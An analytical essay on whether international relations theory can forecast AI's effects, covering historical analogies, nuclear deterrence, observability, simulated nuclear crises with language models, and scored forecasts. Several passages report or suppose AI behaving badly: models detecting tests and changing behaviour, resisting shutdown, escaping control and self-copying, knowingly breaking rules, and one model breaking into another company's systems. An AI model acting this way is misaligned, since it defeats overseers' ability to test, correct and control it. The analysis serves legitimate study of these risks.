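In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) draws a third policy from the same period. He likens the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and argues for détente based on AI arms control. He worries that China, fearing an American attack, might act first by asserting control over the waters around Taiwan, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties there.

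He calls the analogy imperfect. One reason is that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while Anthropic expected others to match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. The evidence from the early Cold War for his fear is also mixed. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States during the monopoly, but in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, an exposed outpost much as Taiwan is today. Starting from the same analogy, serious people have recommended a race, mutual sabotage or a treaty, so their choice must come from something else, such as their beliefs about China or about how hard AI is to control.

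### Electricity, radio and the internet

Some analysts prefer to compare AI with technologies that are not weapons. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist cited in the Modern War Institute essay, stresses that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt such a technology widely often mattered more than inventing it. A forecaster who accepts this comparison will focus less on which country reaches AGI first than on which has the engineers and firms to use it.

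Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, classifies AGI as an information technology. Governments have made binding agreements on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, whose tests, numbers or use others could observe. But they have produced only expert reports and voluntary measures for the internet, and nothing for automation. Dumbacher therefore thinks norms and regulations are more likely for AGI than arms control.

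The forecast is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Dumbacher has three information technologies to learn from, and one of them, radio, is a doubtful case. The International Telecommunication Union's radio regulations are a binding treaty, but they leave governments largely free to use radio for military purposes. Dumbacher also counts autonomy as a weapons technology and automation as an information technology, and it is hard to say which category AGI belongs in.

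Electricity is also an imperfect precedent for AI. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants before electric motors paid off, but a company can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. Unlike electricity, AI also helps to improve itself, and it already writes most of the code at the laboratories that build it. These differences are reasons to expect faster adoption than Ding's cases imply, but they don't show how much faster.

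### Whether anyone can do without analogies

Analogies often mislead, but policymakers cannot judge AI purely on its own facts instead. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that people need some theory to interpret facts, or even to recognize them, and that "pure empiricism is impossible". In one experiment he described, people took longer to identify playing cards with the wrong colors, and at first some mistook them for normal cards. Expectations have the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about a rival's intentions nearly always is. Jervis added that too little attachment to a theory can be as bad as too much. For example, Winston Churchill was right about Hitler without weighing each German action with an open mind.

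The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* argues that the logic of analogy is flawed but accepts that leaders in a crisis have only history to go on. If so, an official who refuses to compare AI with anything will probably still rely on an analogy, but one they haven't examined.

This defense is persuasive, but it doesn't show that examining an analogy helps. Ball's list of differences was good, and Johnson sent the troops anyway. The best evidence that it can help comes from Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong's "Structured Analogies for Forecasting" (2007), in which experts predicted decisions in eight real conflicts. Experts using their unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, barely better than chance. Other forecasts came from a fixed procedure in which experts listed as many analogies as they could, rated how similar each was, and noted how each had turned out. An administrator then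 used the lists to derive forecasts, which were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

Those experts may simply have known more, and eight conflicts is a small sample. The procedure also needs cases whose outcomes are known. Experts can list plenty for a dispute over chip exports, but for a state that acquires superintelligence before its rivals, they would have to start with cases that they themselves rated as not very similar.

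## The argument that AI has no precedent

Experts may struggle to find good analogies for superintelligence because there are none. Human beings have run every state that acquired a powerful new technology, including the atomic bomb. If AI changes that, IR theories could lose their subject, since they explain how states run by people behave. The argument has three premises:

1. AI may act as an agent, choosing among courses of action rather than carrying out choices that people have made.
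2. AI may improve itself, so that its abilities quickly outgrow those of its makers.
3. AI may escape its makers' control and pursue goals that nobody meant to give it.

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence has three dangers: a country could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. They call the first two "new versions of old concerns in IR". Loss of control is the new danger, and they consider any analysis that ignores it "drastically incomplete".

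People could lose control of an AI system they built. Developers reward a model for behaving as they want, but many different goals can produce the same behavior. A model whose goal is to help people and one whose only goal is to get high ratings might act identically in training and very differently afterwards. Tests may not reveal the difference, because leading models can often detect them and sometimes change their behavior in response. A system can also achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't shut down, so it could resist its makers without being hostile to them.

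A race makes this more dangerous because caution takes time and the least careful competitor may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five laboratories can each release a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Nobody knows how likely loss of control is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

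Some of the premises challenge IR theory more than others. A government that let a loyal AI set its strategy would still be a single actor seeking survival, as Waltz's structural realism assumes. The theory can therefore accommodate AI that acts as an agent, but not AI that rules over states.

Rendall and colleagues even use realist ideas to explain the new danger. They note that the reasons to expect AI to seek power resemble structural realist arguments about states. They also describe a possible security dilemma between people and machines. In it, people fear that AI will gain power over them, AI expects people to shut it down, and each has a reason to strike first.

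### Why AGI might leave nuclear deterrence intact

Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". James Fearon, whose bargaining models help explain preventive war, thinks policy analysis can't start from that assumption. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he compares such arguments to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If analysts assume AI can do anything, they can imagine endless threats and no defense against them.

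Fearon instead considers what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics. It could not know which of two attack plans a general had chosen by a private coin toss until the order went out. It could not reliably forecast a complicated event that has never happened and that nobody can rehearse.

A surprise attack on another country's nuclear forces is an event of that kind. Suppose the victim has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker will destroy them all with probability

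0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

Even if an attack had a 99.9% chance of disabling each warhead, there would be an 18% chance that at least one survived. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which they may not be, because an attack on the command system could disable many warheads at once. But Fearon expects governments to respond by disconnecting these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and adding decoys. His co-author Andrew Lim has suggested that if AI could find submarines in the open ocean, countries could move them to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

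A perfect missile defense would not be enough either, because a country could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

Fearon concludes that AGI probably won't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival, however rich that country becomes. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. If he is right, a theory of nuclear deterrence from the 1980s would still explain the most important limit on what states do with AGI.

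Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure that nuclear arsenals would be safe, but they also warn against assuming that AI can do anything. They point out that nuclear weapons are old, simple and not networked. However, measures to preserve deterrence could make accidental nuclear war more likely. A government might let more people order a launch in case AI-guided drones killed its leader, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it.

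Nuclear weapons also protect only what a country would plausibly risk destruction to defend. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect that a country with a large lead in AGI could win proxy wars and push its rivals out of contested regions, even if it could not invade the rivals themselves.

Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat can be probable even if it is hard to conceive of. People who had never heard of viruses could not have imagined biological warfare. This fairly answers anyone who dismisses superintelligence because it is hard to define, but it does not weaken the limits that come from physics or missing information. Fearon's list of countermeasures is more open to doubt, because each one depends on the defender noticing the threat in time and being able to trust its own computers.

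The larger gap in Fearon's case, which he admits, concerns AI that no state controls. He lists five security problems that AGI might pose and says he has no considered view on one of them, artificial entities that threaten the world with an agency of their own. His argument is still good evidence that one state could not easily use AGI to disarm another.

### AI as a normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, does address control. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, as Ding does, and rejects the view of AI as a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system's abilities do not automatically give it power, because people decide what it can access and what it may do. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. States and companies would then remain the actors that matter.

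AI models have improved enormously since they wrote, but that alone doesn't refute their argument, because they distinguish progress in AI from the slower spread of its uses. Their confidence about control looks weaker, since Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of security incidents in 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. But people could still investigate those systems afterwards, so the incidents fall far short of a permanent loss of control.

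One can also accept that AI is new without expecting it to overturn IR theory. The essay in India's World that calls AI "not untheorizable" also puts it "in a class of its own", because no earlier invention has imitated and extended human intelligence in the same way. On this view, AI changes the means states use, but they still compete, bargain and fear one another for familiar reasons. That is a sensible reading of events so far, but it depends on "current evidence", and the no-precedent argument is mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

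### Whether governments can observe one another's AI

The assumption that governments can roughly observe one another's strength was reasonable for warships. In the race for dreadnought battleships before the First World War, Britain launched 29 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany launched 17, and each could count the other's ships. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI is much harder to measure, because experts dispute what benchmarks show and nobody knows how a good score would translate into success in battle.

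The leading laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they have released, and even people with special access can struggle to judge them. In "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report" (October 2026), the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A foreign intelligence agency would normally see less than METR did, unless it had a spy or had broken into the company's systems.

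Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain why inspections may not work for AI. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces. By contrast, AI's civilian and military uses look almost the same, so inspectors would need to examine it closely to tell them apart. But AI is part of so many systems that a close examination would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

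They nevertheless assume that other governments will notice breakthroughs toward AGI, because companies build AI commercially and advertise what it can do. Later events partly support this assumption. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview even though it withheld the model from the public. But a rival that relies on announcements learns only what companies choose to disclose, and a government that took over a project could stop the announcements.

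Computer chips are the best evidence against this argument. Few companies can make advanced chips, and each chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second. Miles Brundage, another contributor, suggests that inspectors could work out how much computing power a country has and ask the country to account for most of it. They would need to keep the unexplained remainder small, but they would not need to examine every model.

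How small depends on how efficient AI training becomes. If a dangerous training run needs C₀ chips today and the requirement halves every h years, the number needed after t years is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h).

Suppose a training run needs 400,000 chips, the requirement halves every year, and a country has 100,000 chips that inspectors cannot account for. The country could not secretly carry out the run today, but it could in two years. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting chips may therefore delay secret development without permanently preventing it.

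Poor information does not make theory useless, because some theories explain what happens when governments misjudge each other. In Fearon's bargaining model, two states can find a peaceful deal that both prefer to war unless

(p₁ + p₂ − 1) × V > C₁ + C₂.

Each p is one side's estimate of its chance of winning, V is the value of what they are fighting over, and each C is what one side expects to lose by fighting. Suppose V is 100 and each C is 20. If both sides think they have a 60% chance of winning, the left of the inequality is 20 and the right is 40, so a deal is possible. If both think they have a 75% chance, the left rises to 50 and no deal will satisfy them both. The theory still works if nobody can observe AI, but an outsider who can't estimate p₁ and p₂ can't use it to forecast a particular war.

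Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI could be more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. The benefit depends on openness, but Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy. Brundage also expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners.

### Whether humans will still make the decisions

The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" to automate part of the decision to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for handing launch decisions to machines, and think such a system might appeal to a weak country that is losing ground.

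*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

AI Frontiers gives a political reason to believe the promises: leaders trust their own judgment and are unlikely to give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to share power with anyone or anything. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none about nuclear decisions. Published requests would not include a secret project, but the broader argument is persuasive and fits what realists would expect of leaders who want to keep power.

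However, a person can make the final decision while relying on AI for much of the judgment behind it. AI may select the intelligence a president sees and the options advisers present. It also helps guide new hypersonic weapons that evade detection until late in their flight. AI Frontiers estimates that these weapons could cut the time for deciding how to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. With so little time, a president may have little choice but to accept a machine's assessment.

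The advice could also depend on which country asks for it. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025) tested seven models from several companies on 400 scenarios. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If officials in Washington and Beijing relied on the same model, its advice might lead them to different decisions.

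### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested what AI does when it makes the decisions itself. The best-known study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had earlier called AI "a decision-making technology". Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

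At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option that the game's accident rule turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The 95% figure is easy to misread. AI Frontiers describes it as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but it refers to whole games. The average game had about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision had only a 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

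1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 95%.

The game's design also encouraged escalation. Accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and they occurred in 86% of games. Some scenarios had a deadline after which the winner took everything. In one, players were told that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

Jensen and colleagues got much lower numbers in 2026 by asking eight models for advice on written scenarios instead of having them play a game. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

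All five answers agreed on 43% of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row on about 44% of prompts, so the result is less erratic than it sounds. This is still low consistency for advice about nuclear weapons.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested language models in a board game in which the opponent had no nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. With the English prompt, the launch rate rose to 93% when the model was told to write its analysis in English, and was 37% when it was told to write it in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

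The three studies from 2026 all tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | A single move against an opponent that can't retaliate | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Payne, games with a deadline | A long crisis against a nuclear-armed rival | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 8 of 8 games |
| Payne, games without a deadline | The same, with no deadline set | Crossed it in 1 of 6 games |
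| Jensen and colleagues | Advice to a nuclear-armed state | Recommended a nuclear threat or use in between 8% and 23% of answers |

These numbers measure different things, but they make it hard to say that the model has any general tendency to use nuclear weapons. Its behavior depends heavily on the situation and how researchers describe it.

### Why a simulation may not predict a government

Payne uses the games to test IR theories as well as AI, and reports strong support for power transition theory. Players in the relevant scenarios talked about seizing opportunities before the balance of power shifted. But they were largely repeating the theory they had been given. The instructions had told one player that it was a rising power, and the other that it was in decline and would invite challenges all over the world by backing down. One player even cited the instruction that "this opportunity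 may not come again".

A closing window of opportunity may not influence a model's answer when the prompt puts less stress on it. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked an older model, GPT-4o mini, whether to invade another country in 640 versions of five scenarios, running each version 100 times. The average answer was 35 on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). Strong public support for war raised the answer by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. A closing window made no significant difference in most scenarios.

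Some of Payne's results could support opposite conclusions. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint and lost all four of its games against other models. Payne counts this against structural realism, because GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal and still lost. But he counts the same losses in favor of Mearsheimer's view that rivals will exploit a state that holds back. To test realism, he would have needed to say beforehand which result would count against it.

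Even a perfectly designed game would be uncertain evidence about governments. A model has no family in the target city, no general who might refuse an order and no election to lose. It was also trained on decades of writing about nuclear strategy, so any resemblance to a strategist's reasoning may come from that writing. Models also change quickly, and stronger ones have already replaced most of those in these studies.

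Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial" and thinks such simulations need checking against what is known about human reasoning. One way to check is to have models predict decisions from real crises that could not have been in their training data, and compare their accuracy with that of experts. Until someone does that, the simulations are better evidence about the risks of taking a model's advice than about what the American or Chinese government would do.

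### Which propositions would survive

Whether AI is new is a separate question from whether existing theory is useless. The table covers each premise, along with the possibility that governments can't observe one another's AI.

| If this holds | Propositions that survive | Propositions that lose their basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes major decisions but remains loyal to a government | The security dilemma; the difficulty of trusting promises; deterrence through retaliation | Claims about what leaders fear or what voters will accept |
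| AI improves itself very quickly | Motives for preventive war; the difficulty of trusting promises | Slow balancing; treaties that take years to negotiate |
| Governments can't observe one another's AI | The security dilemma, probably in a worse form; war caused by overconfidence on both sides | Arms control based on counting capabilities; forecasts that need a measured balance of power |
| AI escapes control, but states survive | Rivals' shared interest in preventing a disaster; a security dilemma between people and AI | Treating states as the only major powers; deterrence against an opponent whose goals are known |
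| AI rules over all states | Very little | Every theory that starts from anarchy |

Constructivism is hard to place in the table. Many constructivists think a taboo on using nuclear weapons has helped prevent nuclear war since 1945, and Payne found little sign of one in his games. If the taboo depends on human horror at what the weapons do, it might not restrain a machine. But in Touchent's study, Claude models that reasoned in Japanese raised moral costs the prompt never mentioned. Touchent suggests they drew on Japanese writing shaped by the experience of the atomic bomb, but could not inspect their training data. If that is the reason, shared ideas can influence a machine's decisions through the texts it learns from, much as constructivists would expect.

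Deterrence would change more if AI escaped human control. Governments deter one another by threatening things they are known to value, such as cities. A system that can copy itself onto computers around the world has no capital city to threaten, and its makers may not know what it values. A threat might still work if the system needed particular chips or power stations to reach its goals, but people would first have to find that out.

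A forecaster can allow for these possibilities without giving up on theory. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that human-run states will still control AI in 2035, and that theory puts the risk of a great-power war by then at 10% if they do. For the other 20%, theory gives no guidance, so the risk could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall risk is then between

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%

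and

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%.

If the chance that states keep control is 95%, the range narrows to between 9.5% and 14.5%. If it is 50%, the range widens to between 5% and 55%, and theory barely constrains the overall risk. The usefulness of IR theory for forecasting therefore depends on a probability that can't be derived from the theory and that AI researchers disagree about.

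## Forecasts already made about AI and world politics

People published forecasts about AI and world politics long before anyone knew whether human-run states would keep control of it. Some are now old enough to check, but few included a probability, so most can be judged only as right, wrong, early or late.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2025

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google's business in China, expected China to gain on the United States in every main area of AI within five years and to lead in some, such as face recognition. Lee thought the age of discovery in AI was over because deep learning had already been the big breakthrough. He expected success to depend on data, ambitious entrepreneurs and a helpful government, and he believed China had all three.

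China gained on the United States, but later than Lee expected. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) in *AI and the Future of National Security*, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 17 points in 2023, when Lee's five years ran out, to about 3 points in 2026. The strongest public models are still American. The main step in Lee's argument failed because large language models were another breakthrough, and American companies were the first to turn them into products. His prediction that AI would concentrate wealth "in the hands of a few companies in China and the United States", which Kreps and colleagues quote, looks more accurate.

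Graham Allison made a similar forecast with a later deadline, the end of 2031. Allison is the Harvard political scientist who popularized the "Thucydides Trap", a version of power transition theory. In a 2021 report on the technology rivalry, he and his colleagues wrote that China already led the United States in some technologies and would, on current trajectories, overtake it in others within ten years.

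Predictions about the American chip export controls of October 2022 are harder to score because they had no deadline. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill", and many people expected it to cripple Chinese AI. Others expected it to fail. Peter Wennink, then head of the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, said in January 2023 that China would eventually develop its own machines.

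Neither side has clearly won. Chinese laboratories now make the best open-weight models, so the controls did not cripple them. But those laboratories still want American chips. "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. The controls were also never fully tested, because Chinese companies could rent those chips abroad and Washington kept changing the rules.

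Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that startups could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave such a powerful technology in private hands. With two years left, Washington has moved closer to the companies without taking over their work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a June 2026 memorandum in which the president told the Pentagon to adopt leading models faster. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, according to "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026). A supporter of the forecast could eventually call an arrangement like this "some form of government AGI project", so the phrase needs a definition before 2028.

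"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is far more specific. In it, China's best models are about six months behind America's in mid-2026. The Chinese government then merges its leading laboratories into one national effort, and in February 2027 its spies steal the leading American model. The lag was about right, but there is no public sign of the merger. American security agencies were still accusing six separate Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs in September 2026, according to The Next Web ("US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...", September 2026). The forecast of the theft can't be checked until February 2027.

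A scenario this detailed will nearly always be wrong somewhere. If it contains ten independent events, each with an 80% chance of happening as described, the chance that all ten happen that way is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Scoring the events separately is fairer. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, still expects fast progress, and its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines than before.

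Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made some of the boldest dated forecasts in his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He thought AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. This was too early. In April 2026, the best model on a METR test could complete software tasks with 80% reliability only if they took human experts up to about an hour and a half, and the wave of mathematical results came later that year. Brundage also expected AI to transform cybersecurity by the end of 2025. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a little over three months after that date.

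His main forecast is that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. That still looks hard to achieve. Epoch AI's "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

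| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 | Use of IR theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee: China gains everywhere and leads in some areas | 2023 | Gap narrowed, mostly after the deadline | None |
| Allison: China overtakes in more technologies | End of 2031 | Not yet due | Power transition, as background |
| Chip controls cripple Chinese AI | No date | Has not happened | Often implicit |
| China develops its own chipmaking machines | No date | Cannot be scored | None |
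| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project | End of 2028 | Not yet due | Realist assumptions, historical analogies |
| "AI 2027": China merges its laboratories | Mid-2026 | No public sign | None stated |
| "AI 2027": China steals the leading model | February 2027 | Not yet due | None stated |
| Brundage: superhuman coding and mathematics | End of 2025 | Too early | None |
| Brundage: almost all computer work | End of 2027 | Not yet due | None |

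"Weaponized interdependence", which Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out in 2019, is the IR theory that best fits the chip controls. A state that controls the hub of a global network can cut its rivals off from it, but doing so gives them a reason to build a replacement. The theory explains why the controls would hurt China and why China would try to escape them, but it doesn't predict which effect would be larger by 2026.

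The dates in the table come from the forecasters' beliefs about how fast AI or Chinese industry would advance, not from IR theory, which can explain why governments would compete, spy or take control of a technology. A wrong date is therefore weak evidence about whether realism or any other theory is correct.

Some analysts avoid the problem by offering scenarios, as Bernstein and colleagues recommended for world politics generally. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* describes three five-year scenarios that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in 2020. In one, the United States and China settled into a tense balance. In another, tensions eased as the AI industry grew, and in the third, globalization broke down. The center planned to use crowd forecasts of smaller events to show which future was approaching. This approach is useful for planning,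 but without probabilities the scenarios can't be scored, since almost any outcome would have resembled one of them.

### What experts expected in 2026

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked experts between April and June 2026 what AI would look like in 2035. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the time. One end of the scale meant two or three actors and the other meant dozens.

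The experts split 54% to 46% in favor of dozens. These figures are shares of the experts, not probabilities. Answers clustered toward the two ends of the scale, and only 10% fell between 40 and 60, half as many as if they had been spread evenly. An average would therefore describe a future that hardly anyone expected.

Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* gives a disagreement about technology as the likely explanation for the experts' split over how many actors will have the most advanced AI. If better AI keeps requiring more data and computing power, only a few actors will be able to afford it, but if someone finds a much cheaper method, dozens will. Some of the split may also come from how the experts read the question. The strongest public models today come from three companies in one country, so an expert counting companies and another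 counting countries could agree about the facts and still mark different points on the scale.

Older respondents were less likely to expect concentration. It was expected by 61% of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 53% of the 64 aged 50 to 64, and 32% of the 95 aged 65 or older. In a random sample, a gap as large as the one between the youngest and oldest of these groups would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Giving each group equal weight would make the result about 51% for diffusion and 49% for concentration, so the small majority for diffusion depends partly on how many older people answered. The survey can't show whether the difference is due to age itself or to something that goes with it, such as experience with AI.

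Respondents agreed much more about governance. More than 80% scored the expected coherence of AI governance below 50 out of 100, and the median score was 29. Most thought a binding treaty or a serious accident would make governance more coherent, while 53% thought a US-China conflict would fragment it. Ray and Russett wanted IR scholars to make conditional forecasts like these. Some may be tested before 2035, such as the forecast by more than 65% of respondents that a major open-source release would spread frontier capabilities.

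Three-quarters also expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over states. If they are right, theories built around states will leave out more of world politics in 2035 than they do now.

The Council recruited respondents by email from its own members and from partner institutes abroad, so the sample does not represent experts generally. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America and 3%, or about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific, which is very few given China's importance to the question. While 73% rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, only 39% said the same of AI's technical side, which the main disagreement depended on.

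The Institute for Security and Technology, another American think tank, surveyed people closer to government between April 30 and July 15, 2026. It invited 350 people and 111 responded, of whom 87% were current or former US government staff. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 54% of respondents thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% thought AI would lower it. The rest were unsure or said it would depend on how countries used AI and who was ahead.

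Respondents were not asked how much AI would raise the risk, so someone who expected it to rise from 1% to 1.1% would have given the same answer as someone who expected it to rise to 20%. They also had no majority view of how AI would change conflict. While 32% were unsure, 23% expected new great-power conflict, 19% expected more frequent regional wars and 15% expected no significant change. These practitioners were more confident that AI was dangerous than about what form the danger would take.

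In a survey of national security practitioners and policymakers, the median guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) gives highlights from the launch event, where one of the survey's authors said respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years". But a median of 33% means that the typical respondent thought this would probably not happen.

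Similarly, according to the report's foreword, a majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111.

The institute recruited respondents through its own network and referrals, which probably favored people already worried about AI. All of the respondents were in the United States. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence. Timing may also have affected the answers, since the survey opened soon after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and closed just before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems.

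An earlier survey by the Atlantic Council looked at the balance of power more broadly. Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026) reports that most of its roughly 450 experts, from 72 countries, thought the United States would no longer be the dominant power by 2036, with China having overtaken it economically. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about 64% the size of America's in 2024. To draw level by 2036, it would have to grow faster by

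ln(1 / 0.64) / 12 ≈ 3.7 percentage points a year,

after three years in which it fell behind. At purchasing power parity, however, China's economy is already larger. Whether this forecast comes true may depend on which measure people use to check it.

### Why Kreps favors speed and Brundage fears it

Trained analysts can disagree sharply about the effects of competition over AI. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks a faster race to AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable, while Brundage thinks unrestrained competition invites disaster (Kreps and colleagues).

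Kreps starts from the security dilemma, which she attributes to uncertainty about what a rival can do and what it intends. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while they were still learning to read each other. She predicts that the period before AGI will be similar, because everyone will know that something important is coming but not who is close to it, and that shortening this period would leave less time for a fatal mistake.

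Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. A government considering a blockade could use it to simulate how the other side would interpret the move. If rival governments used similar systems, their forecasts might converge even if their interests did not. She acknowledges that the systems could instead spread the same faulty assumption to everyone.

Brundage agrees that misjudgment could start a war. A government that thinks its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons may feel it has to strike first. He adds the possibility of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. But he thinks speed makes these dangers worse, because competitors in a hurry skip precautions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax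 their safeguards if others did. Outside testers sometimes had only days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months.

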